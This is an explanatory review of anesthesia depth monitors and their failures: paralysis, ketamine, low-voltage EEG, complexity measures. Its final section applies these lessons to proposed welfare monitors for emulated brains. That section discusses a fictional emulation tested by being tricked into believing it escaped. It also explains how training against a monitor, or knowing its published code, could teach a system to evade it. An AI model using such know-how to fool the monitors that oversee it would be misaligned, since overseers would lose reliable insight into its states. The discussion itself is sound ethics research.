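The readings at eye opening are a useful comparison because the women were conscious both then and during surgery. In the propofol study, the estimated drug concentration in the brain was nearly the same at both times, at 2.0 and 2.1 micrograms per milliliter, yet the index was 14 points lower during surgery. Paralysis is the most likely reason, because it would have worn off before the women opened their eyes. Their readings during surgery, typically about 60, were also lower than the 66 or 73 of Schuller's volunteers, who were paralyzed but had no anesthetic.

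Another comparison, *Detection of awareness in surgical patients with EEG-based indices* (2003), tested BIS and a rival monitor, the Patient State Index, in 40 patients with a wider range of readings. Given one responsive and one unresponsive patient, BIS would have ranked them correctly 68% of the time and its rival 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the 1997 volunteer study behind BIS, the equivalent figures were 89 to 98%. The difference shows how much the performance of BIS depends on testing it in people who can move.

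The 2017 cohort had similar results under routine care. After intubation, depth readings averaged 52 in responders and 43 in other patients, both inside the target range, with a standard deviation of 16 in each group. If the readings followed a bell curve, an alarm set at 60 would have sounded for about a third of the responders and one in seven of the others. Half of the responders showed signs of sympathetic activation, such as a rise in heart rate, compared with 2.4% of the other patients. In this study, the traditional signs seem to have identified responders at least as well as the index.

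Linassi and colleagues go further and conclude that anesthesia guided by a monitor may be less likely to prevent connected consciousness. During the main part of the anesthetic, 53% of monitored patients responded, compared with 26% of the others. But the monitored patients came from only four studies, in which researchers aimed for light anesthesia. One aimed for a BIS of 60 to 70. In another, which used a monitor called Narcotrend, all 12 patients responded. None of the seven randomized trials in the analysis used a monitor to guide the dose. The comparison shows that aiming for a high reading leaves many patients conscious, but not whether using a monitor with a lower target would do harm or good.

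### Patients who respond with the expected EEG

Anesthetists who read the EEG itself, instead of relying on an index, look for slow delta waves together with a frontal alpha rhythm. Kaiser, Knapp and colleagues (2021), in *Das quantifizierte EEG im elektroenzephalogrammbasierten Monitoring während Allgemeinanästhesie*, a German teaching article, explain why this pattern seemed a good sign. Propofol and the common anesthetic gases make cells in the thalamus and cortex harder to excite, which produces these waves and also limits how much of the pain signal from surgery reaches the cortex.

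Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017), in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*, tested whether the alpha-delta pattern guarantees unconsciousness. They recorded the frontal EEG of 90 patients from three centers in the 2017 cohort study, and decided in advance that a single patient who responded while showing the pattern would disprove the idea. Six patients responded, and three of them showed the pattern. Those three had EEG spectra similar to those of patients at the same hospitals who did not respond. The other three responders, who did not show the pattern, had received ketamine and less anesthetic gas, and they responded longer after intubation. None of the depth indices the researchers calculated could reliably distinguish patients who responded from those who did not.

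Three patients are enough to show that the pattern does not guarantee unconsciousness, but it may still be useful, since a patient with the pattern may be much less likely to be conscious than one without it. Kaiser and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Gaskell, still teach anesthetists to use the pattern, and describe a mismatch between the frontal EEG and the patient's behavior as rare. The finding is stronger evidence against replacing the existing indices with alpha power. Alpha power had been one of the few measures that correctly classified paralyzed volunteers as awake, but those volunteers were either wide awake or deeply sedated. Gaskell's three patients had strong alpha waves and could still follow an instruction.

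Researchers in Liège, Belgium, have looked for signs of consciousness deeper in the brain using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Their conference poster, *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia* (Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues, 2024), reports a study of 25 healthy volunteers who received propofol, a small dose of an opioid, and a paralyzing drug with one arm isolated. The researchers lowered the propofol, applied a painful stimulus, and asked yes-or-no questions. Ten volunteers responded. This 40% rate is a result of the study's design, because the researchers set the propofol dose by an up-and-down method meant to find the level at which about half of people respond.

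In the responders, activity in the thalamus rose and fell more closely with the default mode network, a set of regions most active during inward thought, and less closely with a network involved in deliberate control. Areas that handle hearing and movement were also more closely linked. This link may result from the test, because the responders had just been listening to questions and moving a hand to answer. Responders may also have received less propofol, which would explain some of the differences. Even if the thalamus result holds up, a forehead sensor could not detect it directly.

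### The dispute over unremembered responses

In a 2015 debate, Pandit, Russell and Wang disagreed about what a squeeze means. Pandit argues that responses come in grades, from no movement to moving unprompted to alert the staff, and that each grade reflects a different mental state. A patient who moves only on command may be in a state he calls dysanesthesia, in which they can follow speech but do not experience the surgery in the normal way. He thinks this may be adequate for surgery. Russell and Wang reply that the grades are less distinct than he claims, and that a patient with one usable hand has little opportunity to do more. They would treat every response as consciousness, because an anesthetist who dismisses some responses as harmless may leave a patient awake.

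Pandit (2025) makes the skeptical case in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*. Patients in these studies almost never use the free hand to attract attention, though a person who could feel the surgeon cutting would be expected to. They respond at low doses, seldom remember it, and do not seem to suffer lasting trauma. He also points to two studies totaling 300 unparalyzed patients under fairly light anesthesia, none of whom moved on command. One of his own studies, *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"* (2025), found the same in patients monitored with BIS.

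Since none of the 300 patients responded, the rule of three suggests that the true rate is probably below 1%, well under the 4.6% that Sanders and colleagues found in 2017. But Pandit's unparalyzed patients were breathing for themselves, typically through a device that sits above the vocal cords, whereas Sanders's patients had just had a tube passed between their vocal cords. Intubation is a strong stimulus, and that alone might account for the difference.

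Pandit's explanation is that paralysis wakes people up. When the brain sends an instruction to move, it keeps a copy and compares it with the sensations the movement should produce. In a paralyzed patient, those sensations never come. Pandit proposes that this mismatch arouses the cortex, more strongly when the whole body is paralyzed than when one arm is free. Nobody has tested this directly in surgical patients. If it is true, it explains why unparalyzed patients do not respond, but it also means that paralyzed patients in ordinary surgery, who have no free arm, should be more aroused than the patients in the forearm studies.

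Across the two cohorts, a little under half of the 49 responders squeezed to signal pain, which is the main difficulty for the view that responders are comfortable. A squeeze does not show where the pain was or how bad, and a tight cuff is itself uncomfortable. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from before the first incision, so it does not test Pandit's claim that responders are cut off from the experience of surgery.

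Pandit and Nimmo suggest that responders may be in much the same state as patients who have a procedure under sedation, talk to the staff, and later forget everything. Doctors and patients accept that. However, sedated patients have agreed to be partly awake and can groan, pull away or ask for more of the drug, whereas a paralyzed patient expects to be unconscious and can do none of these things. *ConsCIOUS-3* (Sanders, Carayannis and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 60% of the public thought it unacceptable to be aware during an operation, even without remembering it afterward.

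The disagreement is partly moral. Forgetting pain does not undo the harm if pain is bad because of how it feels at the time, but a minute of forgotten pain may matter very little if the harm lies in its effect on the rest of a person's life. We cannot settle this with data on memory, and most people probably give some weight to both views.

The monitor's accuracy does not depend on the moral question. A patient who follows a command at a reading of 50 is conscious at 50, even if they feel no pain and remember nothing afterward. Yet a trial that counted only recall, as B-Aware and its successors did, would have recorded all 34 of Russell's isoflurane patients as successes. If the 2017 rate is typical, such trials detect only one in every 25 to 45 conscious patients. No large randomized trial has measured how well monitoring prevents responses to commands.

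Evidence about lasting harm is too thin to support either side. Sanders and colleagues cite work linking awareness during surgery and implicit memory to low mood, dissatisfaction and post-traumatic stress disorder. Pandit and Nimmo note that no large study has followed responders for psychological problems. The ConsCIOUS2 interviews took place within a day and again after a week, too early to diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder, which requires symptoms lasting at least a month. Even if none of the 49 responders in the two cohorts was harmed, the true risk could be as high as 6%.

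### ConsCIOUS-3 and the missing evidence

Researchers could look for a treatment that prevents responses and then test whether patients do better with it. Sanders and his colleagues suspect that responses persist because propofol and the anesthetic gases barely suppress the brain's noradrenaline system, which keeps a person alert to their surroundings. The sedative dexmedetomidine does suppress it. Their trial, ConsCIOUS-3, tested whether adding the drug before intubation would help. *Noradrenergic suppression to reduce electroencephalographic arousal after intubation* (Kramer, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

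The trial randomly assigned patients aged 18 to 40 to receive dexmedetomidine or a placebo, and analyzed 51 of them. Its main outcome was the rise in BIS after intubation, which was about one point smaller with dexmedetomidine. That difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 4.9 points smaller to 2.6 points larger). Only one patient, in the placebo group, responded to commands.

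The result provides almost no evidence about whether dexmedetomidine prevents connected consciousness. The researchers planned the trial as a pilot, and its registry entry, ANZCTR's *ConsCIOUS-3* (2022), shows that they chose the number of patients to detect a ten-point difference in BIS. The forearm studies had already shown that BIS is an unreliable guide to who will respond. The protocol also required anesthetists to adjust the propofol until BIS was between 40 and 50 before inserting the tube, so the dexmedetomidine group received less propofol. The trial therefore compared two ways of reaching the same BIS range. Detecting a fall in responses from 11% to 5.5% would require roughly 430 patients in each group, by the formula used earlier for the awareness trials.

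Researchers could test Pandit's theory with fewer people by giving two groups the same anesthetic and the same breathing tube, paralyzing only one group, and giving both the same commands. If paralysis causes the arousal, the unparalyzed group should respond much less often. If intubation causes it, the groups should respond at similar rates.

To find out whether responders suffer, researchers would have to ask them during surgery about distress as well as pain, and perhaps whether they want more anesthetic. Researchers could also wake volunteers soon after an experience and ask about it before the memory fades, as *The relationship of bispectral index values to conscious state* did with propofol and dexmedetomidine, but they can't do that in the middle of an operation. To check for lasting harm, they would have to interview responders and similar patients who did not respond several months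 after surgery, using interviewers who don't know which patients responded. At the response rates in the two cohorts, they would have to test between about 900 and 2,200 patients to find 100 responders.

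## Ketamine and other states outside the calibration data

The bispectral index did poorly in Russell's patients even though they received isoflurane and propofol, two of the drugs used to develop it. Its formula is based on how the EEG and responsiveness were related under a few drugs, in people with ordinary EEGs. Under a different drug, or in an unusual brain, the monitor will still show a number, but the same EEG can accompany a different state.

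### Ketamine raises the index while anesthesia deepens

Propofol and most anesthetic gases strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal. Ketamine mainly blocks the NMDA receptor, which responds to glutamate, the main excitatory signal. At lower doses, ketamine seems to act most strongly on inhibitory neurons, releasing the cells they normally restrain, which could explain why blocking an excitatory signal doesn't quiet the brain. Chauhan and Khan present this as a model, not a settled explanation. Whatever the mechanism, the cortex stays active in a patient made unresponsive by ketamine.

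After a single anesthetic injection of ketamine, the frontal EEG alternates between slow delta waves and bursts of gamma activity at about 27–40 Hz. Power between about 10 and 24 Hz falls. Within minutes, steadier gamma activity replaces the alternating pattern, and the patient remains unresponsive.

The index compares almost exactly these frequencies. Its relative beta ratio is the logarithm of power at 30–47 Hz divided by power at 11–20 Hz, and ketamine raises the first and lowers the second. As an illustration, if the drug doubled the first and halved the second, the ratio would rise by log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6, which would add about 12 points under Morimoto's rule for readings above 60. Chauhan and Khan also think the extra fast activity is the most likely reason for high readings.

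Anesthetists most often encounter the problem when they add a little ketamine to another anesthetic for pain relief. The effect depends on the dose and how they give it. Esketamine, in the last two rows, is one of the two mirror-image forms of the ketamine molecule.

| Main anesthetic | Added drug | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol, index near 40 | Ketamine, 0.5 mg/kg injection | Rose to 63.5 on average |
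| Propofol, index near 40 | Ketamine, 0.2 mg/kg injection | 42.0 on average, no different from salt water |
| Sevoflurane | Esketamine, 0.125 mg/kg per hour | Up 5 to 6 points after 45 to 60 minutes |
| Sevoflurane | Esketamine, 0.25 mg/kg per hour | Up 11 to 12 points; above 60 in just over half of patients |

Ketamine adds to the effect of propofol, so these patients were probably more deeply anesthetized as their readings rose. An anesthetist who follows the readings will give them more anesthetic. In one randomized comparison during major surgery, patients received the same hourly dose of ketamine either as hourly injections or as a steady infusion. The index rose more after the injections, and anesthetists gave that group more gas to keep it below 60.

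Chauhan and Khan advise anesthetists to treat a rise in the index after ketamine as a possible drug effect, and to judge depth from the dose of the main anesthetic, the raw EEG and the state of the operation. No trial has tested this advice. It could lead an anesthetist to dismiss a real awakening, since the index rises then too. In the earlier illustration, 1 patient in 1,000 is aware and the monitor detects 90% of them. If the index is above 60 in 54% of the other patients, as it was after an hour of the higher esketamine dose, only about 1 alarm in 600 is true, and the anesthetist has good reason to ignore all of them. An alarm on the exhaled gas remains informative in this situation, but it is not available for a patient on propofol.

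The formula also does not fit infants. Their slower rhythms mature with age, and infants under sevoflurane lack the frontal alpha waves that adults show. Chauhan and Khan cite a study of 50 children aged 4 to 24 months in which 70% had unexpectedly high depth indices during stable anesthesia.

### Experience cut off from the room

A patient who lies still under ketamine may be having a vivid experience. Chauhan and Khan describe a study in which every participant who emerged from ketamine reported long, vivid dreams unrelated to the surroundings, while nobody reported such dreams after propofol or xenon, another anesthetic gas. Like propofol and sevoflurane, ketamine weakens the signals from the front of the brain to the back, which may be why the experience doesn't include the room.

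In 2025, Van Maldegem, Vohryzek and colleagues looked for a sign of this hidden experience in brain scans. Their paper, *Connectome harmonic decomposition tracks the presence of disconnected consciousness during ketamine-induced unresponsiveness*, reanalyzed data from a study in Liège. Fourteen healthy volunteers enrolled and 13 finished the scans, but the researchers discarded data from five of them because of agitation and movement, leaving eight. The volunteers lay in a functional MRI scanner while the ketamine concentration rose in steps, first to light sedation and then until they no longer squeezed an investigator's hand on request.

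The analysis resembles a Fourier transform, but it works across space instead of time. It breaks each image of cortical activity into patterns that follow the brain's wiring, from coarse ones that cover large regions to fine, localized ones. Earlier work had found more coarse patterns under propofol and in unresponsive patients with brain injuries, and more fine ones under LSD. The team therefore predicted that unresponsive ketamine volunteers would look like propofol patients if the measure tracked responsiveness, but would have patterns at least as fine as in waking if it tracked consciousness.

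Fine patterns increased, as they did under LSD and low-dose ketamine, whereas they decreased under propofol and after brain injury. All eight volunteers described dreams, though the researchers collected the accounts informally, by telephone, after the experiment.

Van Maldegem and colleagues conclude that the method can follow consciousness in unresponsive people, at least at the group level. Their data show that it does not simply follow responsiveness, but cannot separate consciousness from the presence of ketamine, because nobody in the study was unconscious on the drug. The same shift toward fine patterns had already appeared under light sedation and grew with the dose, as a plain drug effect would. *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a review of the field, raises the same objection to experiments that probed the brain with magnetic pulses, in which only the volunteers given ketamine dreamed.

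Because of these dreams, whether a high index under ketamine is an error depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A reading of 65 in a dreaming patient is a false alarm for awareness of surgery but correct for consciousness, though the fast waves that produce it don't show that the patient is dreaming. Heart rate and blood pressure, the older signs, are no more reliable. In the Liège volunteers, who were not having surgery, average heart rate rose from 70 to 108 beats per minute and mean blood pressure from 94 to 120 mmHg. An anesthetist could easily mistake those changes in a surgical patient for waking.

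### False alarms and misses

The index can be wrong in two directions, and each does a different kind of harm. A false alarm usually leads to the patient getting extra anesthetic, which carries a further risk for older people because their brain activity is more easily suppressed. These harms are real, but they don't leave the patient in pain.

Unlike a false alarm, a miss (a low reading in a conscious patient) can hide suffering. The reading looks the same as it would if the patient were unconscious, so the anesthetist has no reason to intervene and leaves the dose alone or even cuts it. If the patient is in pain, staff are less likely to look for other signs because the reading is low.

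Moving the target reduces one error but increases the other. If anesthetists keep readings below 55, as Myles and colleagues suggested, fewer patients will be conscious at an approved reading, but more will get more anesthetic than they need. This works only if awake people reliably have higher readings than unconscious ones, and some awake people have readings near 40.

### Awake at 40

In a 1998 letter, Schnider, Luginbuhl and colleagues described a volunteer in a pain experiment in Bern who had a bispectral index of 40, although he was fully conscious and had received no drug. The electrodes made good contact, the monitor's signal quality rating was good, and the reading was similar three days later. His raw EEG looked like the other volunteers' except that the waves were slightly smaller.

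Four weeks later neurologists recorded a full EEG and diagnosed an inherited low-voltage pattern, in which the waves do not exceed 20 microvolts anywhere on the head. The pattern occurs in 5 to 10% of people and is not linked to any brain disorder. The letter does not explain how small waves produced a low number. The burst suppression test may be responsible, because it counts stretches under 5 microvolts as flat and a low-voltage EEG spends more time near that limit.

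Most of these people presumably have ordinary readings, or anesthetists would constantly see awake patients with readings in the 40s. The team also used an early version of the software (3.11) and placed electrodes on the top of the head instead of using the usual forehead strip. Their advice to check the reading while the patient is awake is still easy to follow, and it would reveal a strange baseline before the anesthetist relies on it. But even if the baseline is normal, a drug can distort the reading later.

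The same volunteer then breathed two anesthetic gases. On nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, his index fell further while he still responded promptly. On xenon it rose, although the gas was sedating him. One unusual brain cannot show what happens in general, but Chauhan and Khan also report that the index tracks nitrous oxide poorly. Nitrous oxide weakens alpha and delta waves and strengthens fast beta waves, whereas xenon slows the EEG much as conventional anesthetics do. Both gases block the NMDA receptor, as ketamine does, yet all three drugs produce different EEGs, so a drug's target does not predict how the index will behave. Researchers have to test each drug, and preferably each combination.

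Low readings can also occur without drugs or an unusual EEG. In *Hypnosis measured with monitors of anesthetic depth* (2023), Zech, Seemann and Hansen played a standard hypnosis recording to 56 volunteers, whose average index fell from 97.7 to 86.4. In *Trance states during a mind–body intervention monitored by BIS* (January 2026), Zech, Busch and colleagues reported a similar fall in 54 volunteers who followed a half-hour recording of small movements, body awareness and rest. These averages are far above the surgical range. In *Within-subject and between-subject variability in responses to a mind-body intervention* (July 2026), the same team had six volunteers repeat the exercise up to ten times over three or four days, and the index dipped to around 40 in some of the 58 recordings.

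Relaxed muscles may explain much of the decline that the researchers read as a sign of trance. Neither 2026 paper reports the forehead EMG. In *Bispectral Index Alterations and Associations With Autonomic Changes During Hypnosis*, Dunham, Burger et al. (2021) measured it in three hypnotized colleagues and found that it fell together with the index (correlation 0.76). A correlation in three people does not show whether the muscles or a calmer brain caused the drop. Closing the eyes alone lowered the index by about six points in the Seoul trial described earlier. The 2023 study also found no relation between the index and how deeply hypnotized the volunteers felt, which counts against trance as the explanation.

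Some volunteers may have dozed off. They lay on a mat with their eyes closed, some grew bored with the repeats, and the lowest readings came at midday. The team did not test whether anyone could respond at a reading of 40. Schuller's paralyzed volunteers, who could signal that they were awake, are far better evidence that the monitor can miss awareness. The trance recordings mainly show that the index can fall far without any anesthetic.

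### Measures drawn from theories of consciousness

A measure based on a theory of what consciousness requires might be more reliable under new drugs than one fitted to people's responses. Several leading theories propose that a conscious brain combines information from distant areas and passes through many different states. Researchers estimate how well the brain combines information by measuring connectivity, the degree to which signals at different sites vary together. They estimate the variety of its states with measures of complexity, such as the Lempel-Ziv count of distinct patterns.

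Both measures fall under anesthesia, but anesthesia puts a drug in the brain as well as taking consciousness away. To separate these effects, Pal, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, studied rats that woke up with the drug still in them. The rats breathed sevoflurane at a surgical concentration throughout. The researchers used a fine probe to deliver carbachol, which mimics the brain's arousing chemical acetylcholine, into either the prefrontal cortex at the front or the parietal cortex farther back.

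Every rat given carbachol in the prefrontal cortex righted itself or tried to, and four regained full mobility, but no rat woke when carbachol went into the parietal cortex. Electrodes inside the skull recorded the EEG. In the table, connectivity means coherence at 125–155 Hz, and complexity is calculated from the frontal electrode's signal.

| Site of carbachol | Rats woke | Measure | Before anesthesia | Sevoflurane | Sevoflurane and carbachol |
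|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal | Yes | Connectivity | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Prefrontal | Yes | Complexity | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Parietal | No | Connectivity | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Parietal | No | Complexity | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Connectivity stayed at its anesthetized level in rats that were trying to stand, and recovered only after the sevoflurane stopped. A monitor based on connectivity would have missed that they were awake. Complexity returned to normal in these rats, but it rose nearly as far in the ones that did not wake, so a monitor based on complexity would have sounded an alarm for both groups. Slow-wave power behaved like complexity. Noradrenaline, another arousing chemical, also raised complexity in other groups of rats but woke none of them.

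The connectivity finding is the firmer of the two, because a rat that rights itself is awake by any ordinary standard, even if nobody can ask what it experiences. The rats that stayed down are harder to interpret. The team couldn't test whether they would respond to anything, because they were in a sealed chamber that held the gas, and a rat can be conscious without moving. If they were conscious, the high complexity was correct. However, the connectivity result concerns frequencies well above those that commercial monitors analyze, so it is weak evidence about slower signals between the front and back of the human brain.

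People can at least report what they experienced. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, gave propofol to 20 young volunteers until only a loud call and a hard pinch of the shoulder muscle would rouse them. They woke each volunteer up to three times and immediately asked what, if anything, they had been experiencing. The drug and sedation level stayed roughly constant, so any difference in the complexity measures between awakenings with and without dreams should reflect the experience itself.

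They measured complexity with the Lempel-Ziv count over the last minute of EEG before each awakening and with the perturbational complexity index, the magnetic-pulse method mentioned earlier.

Of 52 awakenings, 24 produced a report of some experience, five produced a report of none, and 23 produced nothing usable. Lempel-Ziv complexity and the magnetic-pulse index both dropped from waking to sedation, the index from about 54 to 22, but neither distinguished awakenings with reports of experience from those with reports of none. Average Lempel-Ziv complexity was 0.278 before reports of experience and 0.270 before reports of none. The magnetic-pulse index was actually lower before reports of experience (21.7 against 27.3), though either difference could easily be due to chance.

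Five reports of no experience are too few to rule out a real difference. The magnetic pulses also stopped a minute before the awakening, so the measurements could have missed a dream that began after that. The review *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* describes two sleep experiments with the same design, in which complexity did not separate dreamers from non-dreamers either. However, *Dreaming during anaesthesia* reports that several studies found faster and somewhat more complex EEG activity with dreaming than with unconsciousness.

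Another part of Bajwa's result does not depend on those five reports. Most volunteers who could give a clear answer said they had been experiencing something, even though their complexity was at levels researchers usually associate with unconsciousness. They may have invented some of these accounts while waking, but they rarely made things up when tested for it, and several described whole scenes. Bajwa and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop calling states unconscious on the basis of low complexity. Learning whether complexity can distinguish dreaming from not dreaming would require many more reports of no experience. At this study's rate, collecting 50 would take about 520 awakenings and 200 volunteers.

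## A proposed welfare monitor for an emulated brain

The operators of a whole-brain emulation could read every variable in the simulated brain. In 2022, the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley proposed using that access to prevent suffering, a strategy they call Access Monitor Prevent (AMP). The operators would first establish what a digital mind's internal states feel like, then monitor those states and prevent the ones that indicate suffering.

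The proposal defines suffering as unpleasant experiences that are morally bad to cause unless something outweighs the harm. Some pain falls outside this definition, such as the mild pain that very spicy food causes someone who loves it.

### The argument for access

Access is the hard step, because researchers have no agreed theory of consciousness to apply to a machine. Saad and Bradley avoid the problem by limiting AMP to digital minds that work as human minds do. Developers could create an advanced digital system only if it was "functionally connected" to some normally functioning human, meaning a conscious, rational adult free of cognitive impairment, psychiatric disorder and drugs. Two systems are functionally connected if the laws of nature allow one to turn into the other in steps that each replace no more than a tenth of the system and preserve the functional organization that determines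 behavior, even if nobody carries out the steps.

To show that such a system would have human-like experiences, they adapt an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers about "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience):

1. Suppose surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with silicon chips that do the same job, until the whole brain is silicon.
2. Suppose the silicon brain has very different experiences and sees green where the person saw red.
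3. Then the experience must change sharply between some two neighboring stages of the replacement.
4. Switching back and forth between those stages would make the color flip. But the functional organization stays the same, so the person would keep insisting that nothing had changed.
5. A rational, attentive person would hardly miss so large a change, so the supposition in step 2 is probably false.

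The argument shows only that the two sets of experiences are similar. This is enough for AMP, because the operators need to know only that a state is far from suffering. The argument also does not require functionalism, the disputed view that any two systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences.

Step 5 is the weakest. The person reports no change because the thought experiment guarantees it, so the argument works only for readers who share the intuition that rational people could not be so wrong about their own experience. Bartlomiej Chomanski's 2022 article on the vulnerability of emulations discusses Mandelbaum's separate objection that consciousness may need neural hardware. If so, an emulation feels nothing and every alarm from a welfare monitor is false. But this is a weak reason not to monitor, because false alarms would waste money, whereas wrongly assuming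 that emulations feel nothing could leave a great many minds in pain.

Once an emulation has passed the test, its operators would watch for functional markers of suffering, including complaints, behavior, and any brain activity that neuroscientists find accompanies suffering in people. They could then shield the emulation from harmful stimuli or change how it processes them. They could not remove its pain center, because the result would no longer be functionally connected to a normal human.

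Saad and Bradley also describe a stricter rule, which they think is morally better. Operators would allow only states that clearly indicate the absence of suffering. Unlike the first rule, this one would forbid unfamiliar states.

AMP avoids many of the problems that the bispectral index had outside its calibration data. An emulation of one healthy adult that stays in ordinary human states should have the same relations between brain activity and experience as that adult.

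### Emma, an imagined emulation

The philosophers Bradley and Saad later raised doubts about monitoring. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenMind, that emulates a human brain in 2080. They offer the story as an example of what could easily go wrong, not as a forecast.

OpenMind combines the brain scans of thousands of volunteers into a single emulation, Emma. At first her processing is barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her states resemble dreaming or psychosis, and only after another million or so can she think consistently. The company then tests whether she shares human values. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, and if she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her neural parameters. The training includes inducing stress, anxiety or fear whenever she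 has an unwanted thought. OpenMind also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her values hold.

Bradley and Saad consider whether OpenMind could protect Emma by monitoring her and keeping her out of states that correspond to suffering in humans. For much of her training, she is in states well outside the normal human range, and neuroscientists may be unable to tell whether she suffers in them. They add that there may be no way to give Emma useful abilities without putting her through millions of subjective years in such states. She might undergo "alien harms", which humans cannot experience or imagine. OpenMind also has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, whether or not Emma suffers.

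In its original form, AMP would deal with the first problem by forbidding Emma's creation. A blend of thousands of brains that can barely think does not match any normally functioning adult, so the early Emma fails the test of functional connectedness. A developer who followed AMP would need an emulation that worked properly the first time anyone ran it.

Saad and Bradley expected that it would be hard to get developers to adopt such a restrictive strategy, so they explored looser versions. One relies on general principles about experience, such as the principle that any experience between two suffering-free experiences is also free of suffering. But to apply this principle, operators would have to know where Emma's strange states lie among possible experiences, which is what they are trying to find out. A patient dreaming on ketamine may have an index between the waking and anesthetized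 values, but the dream is not halfway between being awake and being anesthetized.

### How close emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal causes, with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one.

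Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. Researchers have mapped all the connections in several adult fruit fly brains and are correcting maps of whole larval zebrafish brains. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal. Some simulations have nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but the neurons are much simplified. Bradley and Saad cite a 2021 model of the cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons that ran 600 times slower than real time.

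In the best-known recent attempt, in March 2026, the startup Eon Systems connected a model of the fruit fly brain to a virtual body in a physics simulator. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the virtual fly produced several behaviors. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest, describing the fly as a first step and very much a work in progress. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the researchers found that local circuits spread through the body help coordinate behavior. A model of the brain alone leaves out those circuits.

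Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still omit neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. Neuromodulators include noradrenaline and the brain's own opioids, which dull pain. A welfare monitor can't measure these signals if the emulation doesn't simulate them. An emulation without them might be unable to suffer, or it might suffer in a way that human markers don't capture.

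Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, argued in the 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations* that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and that researchers should judge their treatment by analogy with real animals. According to BioEdge, a bioethics site, he would assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. According to the publisher's announcement, Cision's *Can software suffer?*, he concluded that computational modelers urgently need to safeguard against software suffering.

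Modelers can't rely on size alone to decide when to start worrying about a simulation's welfare. Sandberg has expressed concern about CyberChild, a simulation with only 21 neurons in each brain region, because the regions together formed something like a complete organism. Bradley and Saad, by contrast, mention a 2024 study of Parkinson's disease in which researchers simulated the relevant brain networks on a supercomputer and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on people, have no limitations.

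### Lessons from the operating room

Nobody has built a welfare monitor, so any comparison with depth monitors is reasoning by analogy. The inferences below come from evidence from anesthesia, not from the philosophers' papers.

The bispectral index depends partly on the forehead muscles, so its reading falls when a conscious person is paralyzed. A welfare monitor could fail in a similar way in an emulation that has no muscles. Suppose researchers train the monitor to distinguish runs in which an emulation says it is distressed from runs in which it says it is content. The runs differ in what the emulation does as well as in what it feels. A distressed emulation is choosing words, tensing a virtual face and preparing to pull away, which produces activity in the speech and motor areas. If that activity is the clearest difference between the runs, the monitor will learn to detect the expression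 of distress, and its reading will fall when the expression is blocked, even if the distress continues.

Training could cause the same failure gradually. OpenMind removes unwanted patterns from Emma by adjusting her parameters until they stop appearing. If its engineers treat welfare alarms as unwanted patterns, they will remove whatever the monitor detects, which may not be the suffering. Anesthetists can also focus too much on a monitor's reading, but a patient's brain isn't trained over thousands of rounds to improve it. A developer could avoid this problem by never using the monitor's output in training, though outsiders would have to check that it complied.

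A monitor can also pass a test because the test is too easy. Several EEG measures separated awake people from sedated ones almost perfectly but failed to recognize that paralyzed volunteers were awake. Comparing severe pain with rest would be a similarly easy test for a welfare monitor. A person in severe pain is also alert, surprised and straining to escape, so a monitor could pass by detecting arousal. It would then give a false alarm for an excited emulation and miss one in listless despair.

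Harder comparisons, such as fear with excitement or contentment with resignation, would separate these things. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that Saad and Bradley discuss, would provide a particularly good test. They feel pain but do not find it unpleasant, so a monitor that indicates suffering when they are in pain is detecting the sensation of pain.

The awareness trials missed patients who were conscious during surgery but forgot it. Emma's memory is even less useful as evidence, because OpenMind routinely erases it and returns her to earlier states. An interviewer who asked the finished Emma about her training might hear nothing bad, even if she had suffered a great deal. Researchers would have to ask her during the experience, or save her state before each erasure.

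Even a perfect depth monitor would reveal little about welfare, because a high index does not distinguish a distressed patient from a calm one. An emulation at work would be awake almost all the time, so its level of consciousness could stay constant while its welfare went from good to terrible. A welfare monitor has to measure how unpleasant an experience is, which the makers of depth monitors never tried to do.

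The monitor's designers would also need an observable outcome to fit it to, as the designers of the bispectral index used responsiveness. The obvious candidates are reports of distress and attempts to escape, but OpenMind shapes what Emma says and trains her not to try to escape.

Connor could work out the secret algorithm behind the bispectral index because anyone could buy a monitor and record an EEG. If one company owned both the emulation and the welfare monitor, outsiders would have access to neither the monitor nor the recordings. Publishing the monitor's code would not be enough, because outside researchers would also need saved brain states to run it on. But a developer who knows from the published code exactly what the monitor measures can more easily train an emulation to evade it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the code and have an independent body keep the test cases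 secret.

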